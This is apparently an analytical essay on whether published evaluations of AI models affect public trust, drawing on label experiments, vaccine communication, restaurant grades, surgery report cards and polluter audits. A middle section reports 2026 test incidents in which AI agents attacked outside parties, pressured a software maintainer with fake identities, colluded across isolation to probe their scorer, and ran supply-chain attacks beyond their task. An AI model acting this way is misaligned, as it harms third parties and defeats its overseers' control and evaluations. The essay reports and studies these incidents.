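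A fall in trust could be justified if good systems can easily get certified, because a missing label is then a bad sign. De Almeida and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when certification is slow or biased, because a system without a label may still be good. Similarly, if an evaluator had time to test only the largest developers' frontier models, a smaller developer could lose public confidence merely because the evaluator had not tested its models.

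### What do people want from AI companies?

People may care more about other things a company does than about whether it has a label. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, tested this with 600 people in Singapore, mostly citizens, recruited through Telegram groups. Each participant graded short descriptions of AI companies that varied in five respects: the company's attitude to society and customer feedback, the standards it followed, its training data, the range of conditions its technology could handle, and how fully it explained that technology. After 13 practice descriptions, each person graded 27 more, for 16,200 grades in total.

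Full explanations had the largest effect, raising a company's grade by 1.82 points compared with explaining nothing. Selective explanations raised it by 0.87 points. Listening to customers and envisioning the technology's benefits for society added 1.52 points. Being able to handle many complex conditions, the study's measure of technical performance, added only 0.14.

Following outside standards helped moderately. International industry standards scored 0.62 points higher than a company's own standards, and national ones scored 0.47 points higher, so most of the benefit came from having any outside standard. This is mildly encouraging for third-party evaluation, although following a standard is not the same as having an outsider check that you follow it. The researchers left certification out of the experiment because experts thought it did not yet mean much in practice.

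"Performance" in this study meant coping with varied conditions, and the researchers suspect that participants assumed the technology would work well enough for their ordinary needs. None of the systems was described as dangerous or as having failed a test. The study therefore doesn't show that people care about transparency but not about safety results.

The transparency result is also limited, because participants read that a company "provides full explanations" but never saw one, and they weren't told that they would be able to understand one. They rewarded the company simply for offering explanations. A developer might earn the same credit by publishing a long evaluation that hardly anybody reads, which is the kind of transparency O'Neill and Bardrick criticise.

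The wording of a label seems to matter less. In a preregistered experiment reported in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three short stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The stories differed only in which of the two words they used. On a five-point scale, average confidence in driving with the AI was 3.42 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups also assigned similar amounts of blame and responsibility to the AI.

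In a questionnaire afterwards, the "trustworthy" group rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but not as more capable or more worthy of trust in general. Every participant read one of the two words, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than no label. But the benevolence result suggests that evaluators have a reason to avoid the word "trustworthy", because it may encourage people to credit a machine with goodwill, which no safety test has measured.

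### What happens once people use the system?

Most of these experiments end before participants have used an AI system. In the investment study, Tausch and colleagues then told participants whether their imaginary investment had succeeded or failed. This changed participants' trust substantially, whereas the certificate and the mathematical proof had barely affected it.

In another experiment, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust and made them less vigilant before they began, but these effects weakened once they had seen how the system performed. This account is second-hand, from a commercial website, so it deserves limited weight, but it agrees with the investment study. The drop in vigilance is also a concern, because a certified system can still make mistakes that an attentive user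 would catch.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on warnings, which come closer to an adverse finding about a working AI system. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

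The simple notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18. People also said they were a little less likely to use it again. But the warnings had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them.

In the third MyJob experiment, by contrast, a favourable label raised cognitive trust by about 0.66 standard deviations, six times as much as the warnings reduced trust in performance. The questions differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The label may have had a larger effect because participants in the MyJob experiment had nothing else to go on, while those in the chatbot study had a whole conversation from which to form their own opinion. People may instead respond more to praise than to criticism, but the first explanation seems more likely because experience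 also far outweighed labels in the other two studies. If it is right, experiments with invented tools exaggerate the effect of labels on products people already use.

The chatbot study also shows that trust ratings alone can mislead. The warnings would have looked modestly successful if the study had measured only people's opinions of the chatbot. A published evaluation could likewise lower people's opinion of a frontier model without changing how much they rely on it.

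### From hiring tools to frontier models

Several of these findings may not carry over to reports on frontier models. Most of the experiments showed people favorable results about simple, invented products, whereas reports on frontier models often contain mixed results about rare but severe harms.

The experiments with favourable labels cannot show whether people's trust was warranted. MyJob has no real quality for trust to match, and none of the researchers tested whether people would trust a labelled system less if its certifier had found a problem. The experiments would look just as successful if every system that applied received a label. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a more suitable design. In that study, 418 people in the UK worked through 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions. The study separately examined what participants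 had learned beforehand about the model's limitations and what they then saw of its performance. Because such a system has measurable accuracy, researchers can check whether people trust it about as much as it deserves. A similar study could replace the statement of limitations with an evaluator's report.

The longer MyJob label did better than the short one, but the detail it added was a list of seven more positive points about the system, so the result may not mean that people want detail in general. A forty-page report adds methods, caveats and failures, which could easily lower trust or leave readers unsure what to think.

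The usual measures of trust are also poorly suited to frontier models. Cognitive trust is largely a belief that a system is competent. If a model does well on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, readers could rate it higher on cognitive trust even if they rightly think it is less safe. Studies of frontier models would need to ask about safety directly.

The risks also fall on different people. An applicant who distrusts a hiring system worries about what it will do to her, and she may be able to apply elsewhere. Not using a frontier model, however, won't protect her if it helps a stranger make a biological weapon. Several of these studies measured willingness to use a system, but she could be willing to use a frontier model even if she thought it should never have been released. The experiments' "high stakes" were also fairly modest, with participants rating the consequences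 of the hiring and university-admission tools at 4.3 and 4.7 out of 7.

Finally, people learn about a hiring tool or an investment adviser from its results, and it is reasonable for that experience to outweigh a label. But ordinary experience is a poor guide to rare and severe harms. A person who has had a thousand pleasant conversations with a chatbot has learned almost nothing about whether it would help an attacker, though those conversations may well affect her confidence more than any published evaluation.

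## What happens to confidence when a report contains bad news?

The label experiments mostly tested how people respond to good news. When an evaluator publishes an unfavorable report, readers may change their minds about the model, its developer, and the evaluator. These opinions can move in different directions, so a poll only about "trust in AI" could miss most of the changes.

Confidence in the model should usually fall, because the report is evidence of a danger. Confidence in the developer depends more on how it behaved. A company that invited the evaluator and fixed the fault may be trusted more than one that hid it. Confidence in the evaluator can rise, because an evaluator that only wanted to please developers would not have reported the problem.

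### How bad news can make an evaluator more credible

Suppose the minister who thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe also thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is captured, meaning that it depends so heavily on developers that it publishes a clean report whatever it finds. If the evaluator is honest, it uses the strong test, which gives a clean result for 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones.

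Allowing for capture, she should expect a clean report on 95% of safe models and 55% of unsafe ones. A clean report should then raise her confidence in the model only to

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55) ≈ 80%.

An adverse report would still lower her confidence in the model to about 21%. But it would also convince her that the evaluator was honest, since a captured one would never have published it. She would then give more weight to the evaluator's good reports. If it later gave a clean report on a different model that she also thought 70% likely to be safe, her confidence in that model should rise to about 95%.

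In practice, a captured evaluator might publish a few minor faults to look independent, so an adverse report doesn't prove that the evaluator is honest. Such a report may also make some readers trust the evaluator less. Someone who was sure the model was safe could decide that the evaluator is incompetent, and someone who thinks evaluators exaggerate dangers to attract funding could see the report as another example.

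### Candour about COVID-19 vaccines

The closest experimental evidence comes from vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Participants read either vague information about a vaccine or transparent information about its positive or negative features.

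Disclosing a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it, but increased their trust in health authorities and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Vague reassurance lowered trust without increasing acceptance. If the researchers had measured only acceptance, they would have missed the benefits of disclosure.

A later British study, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), found partly similar results. It compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that included risks and uncertainties. In the experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people on average trusted both kinds of message about equally, and their willingness to be vaccinated did not differ. In the experiment on nuclear power, people on average trusted the balanced message more, but the persuasive message produced more support for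 nuclear power. In both experiments, people who started out negative or neutral about the subject found the balanced message more trustworthy.

Weaker evidence suggests that how authorities present bad news also matters. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People can't always explain their own scepticism well, and the survey left out everyone who had been reassured. Still, the complaint about incomprehensible communication is a warning to anyone who publishes long technical reports. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, an interview study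 in Germany, concludes that the public needs transparent information to trust the process but reacts sensitively to unsettling messages about side effects.

Vaccines differ from frontier models in ways that limit the comparison. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that vaccination carries small, well-defined risks to the individual, and that some countries treat it as a personal medical decision. Nobody can opt out of a frontier model's risks in that way. Candour also does harm when it makes people less willing to accept a good vaccine, but an adverse report on a dangerous model should lower confidence in it.

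Health authorities wanted people to accept the vaccine, so admitting its drawbacks went against their own interest, which may be why people trusted them more. An evaluator has no such interest in promoting a model, and alarming findings may even bring it attention. I therefore expect trust to rise less when an evaluator criticises a developer than when it admits its own mistakes.

### The adverse reports of August and September 2026

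In the summer of 2026, evaluators published several reports on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) admits that agents took action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. On 28 July, during the test, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

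AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to test the limits of what the models could do.

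The report is nearly as critical of AISI. Faulty instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. A reader could reasonably have less confidence in Mythos 5 and in AISI's security after reading the report, but more confidence in AISI's honesty.

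METR was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer for their test worked.

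METR disclosed the limits of its work. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it said were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it knew its data missed some of the activity. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where the report said so.

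METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission is a good reason to trust METR's candour, but also to suspect that some of the wording is gentler than it would otherwise have been.

One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, directed his criticism "entirely at OpenAI" for demanding restrictive terms. He wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. One comment is weak evidence about readers in general, but it shows that a reader can blame the developer for a report's limits without blaming the evaluator.

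AISI's September report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), describes a test of OpenAI's new model before its release. Applying what it had learned, AISI this time used another AI model to simulate everything outside the test. It asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

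Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that clearer instructions made the attacks much less frequent. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to cause them and told the model plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

AISI had again switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, and it thought Astra might have behaved differently because the model recognised the simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. The 29.2% is therefore strong evidence that Astra can ignore a task's limits, but weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

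### How the developers replied

OpenAI (2026) replied to AISI's findings on 4 August, the day AISI published them. It didn't dispute the findings, but stressed that AISI had used reduced safeguards that "did not reflect ordinary deployment" and pointed out that another company's models had taken 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had told OpenAI about the incident only the day before, so the company had little time to influence what AISI published.

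OpenAI also promised to review its approach to third-party testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review could prevent another incident, but it could also give developers more control over what evaluators may test. OpenAI didn't explain in its reply how it would protect evaluators' independence.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI responded to the investigators' complaints before they published. It invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts. It published its own account on 26 August, the same day as METR, according to the dates on OpenAI's *Security* news page. METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

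OpenAI and AISI gave rather different impressions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. But in AISI's tests, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

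Both results can be correct, because a model could behave better than its predecessor across ordinary tasks and worse in scenarios that an evaluator designed around a known failure. But a reader would probably be too confident after seeing only OpenAI's comparison, and might not be confident enough after seeing only AISI's percentage.

OpenAI later made its own account more cautious. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests on 9 September, stating that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI published its report on Astra on 28 September, so that publication cannot have prompted the change.

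### What happened to public trust?

Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*, a Swedish article, reports that 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Most of that rise came well before any of the summer's reports. Pew had already found 52% in August 2023, before Britain founded AISI, and it found 50% in June 2025.

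The Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, shows a similar long decline. Trust in AI fell from 61% worldwide in 2019 to 49% in the latest results that Realtid cites, with 32% in the United States and 36% in Britain. Neither series is frequent enough to show the effect of a single report.

The dates of the events in 2026 show another difficulty.

| Date in 2026 | Outside reports | Other events |
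|---|---|---|
| Late July | | Hugging Face and Anthropic disclose breaches by AI agents during testing |
| 4 August | AISI and the testing firm Irregular disclose incidents | OpenAI replies |
| 11 August | | Press reports that OpenAI has paused some work on Astra |
| 20 August | | Press reports Pew's 52% |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | OpenAI publishes its own account |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
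| Week of 21 September | | Australia's prime minister confirms that an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal |
| 28 September | AISI publishes its Astra results | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

The press reported Pew's latest result before METR's report and AISI's September findings came out, so it cannot reflect either. Even with a perfectly timed poll, it would be hard to separate a report's effect on confidence from the effect of the events around it. The attack on Hugging Face made the news independently of METR, and anyone who heard about METR's findings on 26 August could also have heard OpenAI's version. In August, AISI's report was almost the same event as the incident it disclosed, because AISI's own test had caused the incident.

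Realtid quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling negative opinion of AI a crisis of trust in which people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to deceive them. Readers who become more worried after seeing his remarks may never have heard of AISI.

The press did not always identify the evaluators clearly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) called AISI, a government institute, one of "two independent testing firms". If Americans trust government and private evaluators differently, a description like this could change how they react to the same findings.

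The effect could also be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. If 10% of the public heard about a report and a fifth of them lost confidence in AI as a result, overall confidence would fall by two points. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so a two-point fall would probably go undetected. The 10% and the fifth are hypothetical, but they seem high for a technical report.

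Confidence in developers already had little room to fall. bb.lv's *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people, who were aged 18 to 34 according to Realtid. Most did not trust any of nine prominent AI leaders to act responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei, and 65% distrusted even Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who did best. Someone who already distrusts a company can read an adverse report about its model without changing their opinion.

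### Which decisions followed outside findings?

Company decisions are easier to date than changes in public opinion, but the causes of those decisions are often unclear. OpenAI's promised review of third-party testing clearly followed outside findings, since the company announced it in its reply to AISI and Irregular. In response to the incidents, Irregular also paused its tests and began repairs, and AISI announced tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

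The larger decisions about Astra seem to have depended more on OpenAI's own tests. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported in August that the company was restricting tests of the model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it rated the model "Critical", the cyber level that requires its strongest safeguards, because of its own investigation. AISI had also tested Astra, with the model's cyber filters switched off, but its results did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model with those filters on 3 September.

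Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra the same day, but the shared date doesn't show that the findings caused the decision. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the two without giving a source for the connection.

Internal tests understandably matter more for decisions like these. Developers can test a model throughout its development, while outsiders usually get access late and for a short time. Companies also largely control the public account of their decisions, and may prefer to credit their own vigilance.

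The distinction between internal and outside evidence may be less sharp than it looks, because developers can use an evaluator's findings to decide what to test for next. AISI built its September evaluation around failures from earlier incidents. OpenAI could have done the same when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

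## Did published inspections and ratings change trust and behaviour in other fields?

Governments have published inspection results and ratings in other fields for decades, and researchers have measured the effects. Diners spent more at restaurants with good hygiene grades, and factories in India polluted less once their auditors had reasons to report truthfully. But the most famous claim about restaurant grades, that they cut food poisoning by a fifth, has not held up. Publishing death rates for heart surgery also seems to have harmed the sickest patients.

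These studies mostly recorded what people did rather than how confident they felt. Behaviour is often better evidence than a survey answer, but it leaves some doubt about what people believed when they acted.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the score itself. Inspectors had visited these restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

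Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the change using inspection records and sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants received their cards months before others. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare revenue at restaurants with and without a card in the same quarter.

Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant's revenue was roughly $260,000 a year, so the increase for an A came to nearly $15,000 a year.

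This is good evidence that diners noticed the grades and acted on them, but weaker evidence that they became more confident in restaurants overall, because the comparison group was restaurants still waiting for a card, and restaurants graded A may have taken customers from them. Similarly, the label in the MyJob experiment lowered trust in the next unlabelled tool.

Inspection scores also rose, by 4.4 points or about 5%, but this could mean that kitchens became cleaner or that inspectors became more generous. A change in the scoring rules in July 1997 had already raised scores by about 8 points, presumably without making kitchens cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which inspectors could not influence. They estimated that the grades had reduced these admissions by about 20%.

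### The food-poisoning result

That illness estimate became influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted restaurant grades after the estimate was published. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, somebody cited the estimate in support.

Ho and his co-authors had believed the Los Angeles study themselves. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, they noticed that hospital admissions varied so much that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. To find out how the Los Angeles study had detected one, they collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009, where the original study had covered only 1995 to 1999.

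Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. The main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak ended, illness fell across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
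|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. To check this, Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. The model produced falls of about 24% to 27% there, the same as in Los Angeles.

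They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-related illnesses and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other was rising. After they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found a pronounced decline relative to central and Northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

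Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt that it did. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually across Southern California, which covers more than 55,000 square miles. Instead, the model shows an equally large effect across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998, which the outbreak explains much better than grading does.

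Mandatory grades could still have reduced illness modestly. The corrected estimate of their effect from 1995 to 1999 is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores.

Still, the finding on scores is less convincing without the finding on illness, which was the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner rather than inspectors more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence of growing leniency and cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Diners may have responded sensibly to grades that were less informative than they thought.

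A later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, also found that customers respond to published scores. After the review website Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one. The city was already judging these restaurants by the same threshold, so the extra 9% came from presenting the result more prominently.

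### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise a hospital that took difficult cases would look worse than one that refused them.

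The adjustment could only use recorded information, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more. Surgeons could therefore improve their ratings by turning away patients who were sicker than their records suggested.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 patients are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% risk of dying if they have surgery and a 20% risk if they don't. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 3.6 patients die, and her published death rate is 3.6%. If she turns away the 20 sickest, her published rate falls to 2%, but about 5.6 of the 100 patients die. Unless published rates are adequately adjusted for how ill patients are, they give surgeons a real incentive to turn away very ill patients whom surgery would help.

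Early studies found that care in New York had improved dramatically, but they mostly counted patients who had the operation, so they would have missed the people whom surgeons refused. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also followed elderly people who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons have little control over who arrives at a hospital with a heart attack. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994.

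After the report cards appeared, the number of bypass operations rose, but they shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals also became better matched. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the very ill. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

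Doctors described the same thing in a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite. In it, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Only two states had adopted these report cards, so other changes in those states could have affected the study's results. The study also stops in 1994, and Dranove and his co-authors mention anecdotal evidence that some hospitals took steps to improve, which might have benefited patients later. Still, the survey and the patient data together make the harm hard to dismiss, at least in the short run.

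Developers of frontier models could improve their results by choosing what evaluators see. They could submit a cautious version of a model and leave a riskier one untested, or keep a dangerous model for internal use, where tests before public release would miss it. People who saw only the published results would then gain unwarranted confidence in the models' safety.

### Changing who paid the auditors in Gujarat

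The most encouraging evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Nobody involved thought the audit reports were reliable, even though the rules included safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

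*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
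2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
3. They sent an independent technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the agency would check.
4. At the start of the second year, they told auditors that their pay would depend on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

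The repeat visits strongly deterred falsification even though they covered only a fifth of the readings. An auditor who falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of being checked, would have about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8^10).

The researchers also had the agency make unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspiciously good.

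Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where they had the new incentives, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest people.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

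The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is stronger evidence than the studies of restaurants and surgeons, because random assignment rules out coincidences like the salmonella outbreak. They traced the effect of auditors' incentives on their reports and then on pollution. But they introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell from the experiment which mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own. Moving the money to a central pool without the repeat visits might have achieved much less.

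The audit reports went to the plant and the regulator, so the experiment provides no evidence about public trust. It shows that better evaluations can change behaviour even if the public never reads them.

### Could the same methods work for frontier models?

Simple grades helped in Los Angeles because a diner could read the card at the door and go to another restaurant. A frontier model's safety is much harder to put into a single grade. A model may have strong safeguards and also behave badly when left to work alone, and averaging the two would hide the bad behaviour. Evaluators could publish a separate grade for each risk, but readers would then have to decide which grades mattered.

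Even simple grades can mislead. Kim and Martin (2021) note in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that little is known about what people learn from such ratings. Grades also become less useful as more products earn the top one. By the end of 1998, about 70% of inspections in Los Angeles scored above 90, so an A no longer distinguished a restaurant from most of its competitors. In Gujarat, a fixed limit gave auditors a convenient number to stay under, and AI developers would have a similar reason to aim just inside any published threshold.

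Ratings also need to be based on comparable tests. Restaurant inspectors worked from one list of violations, each worth a set number of points. Results for AI models depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test, which may be why OpenAI and AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders. If a league table combined results from different evaluators, its rankings could easily reflect differences between the tests rather than between the models. A single evaluator could avoid this by testing every model the same way, as Gray Swan's tracker aims to do, but developers would then learn what to prepare for.

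In car crash tests, a laboratory drives different cars into the same kind of barrier at the same speed and measures the forces on dummies. Because road crashes are common and the police and insurers keep records of them, researchers can check whether people in highly rated cars suffer fewer serious injuries in real crashes. Without that check, a manufacturer could design a car that does well in the laboratory but is little safer on the road.

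Researchers can't run the same check for the worst harms from AI, because those harms are too rare. Suppose well-rated models had a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe and badly rated ones had a 2% chance. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 models in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. There are far fewer frontier models than that, and collecting the data would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

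The Los Angeles case shows how hard it is to measure a policy's effect, even on harms that happen every week. The county averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and researchers still mistook the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so better research designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects. Severe AI incidents would probably be rarer, and also more clustered because one widely used model could cause many at once.

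Evaluators can instead measure more frequent events, such as successful jailbreaks or attempts to leave a test environment. These are useful warnings, but they resemble kitchen violations more than cases of food poisoning. Someone would need to show that a lower rate of these events predicts less real-world harm before treating it as proof of safety.

AI models also change so quickly that it is difficult to test them often enough. Los Angeles inspected its restaurants about twice a year, so a grade usually described the same kitchen as it was a few months earlier. By the time AISI published its results on Astra, OpenAI had reportedly built and shelved a successor. An old rating may be a poor guide to a new model, even one with nearly the same name, and users will rarely learn from ordinary conversations that the rating is out of date.

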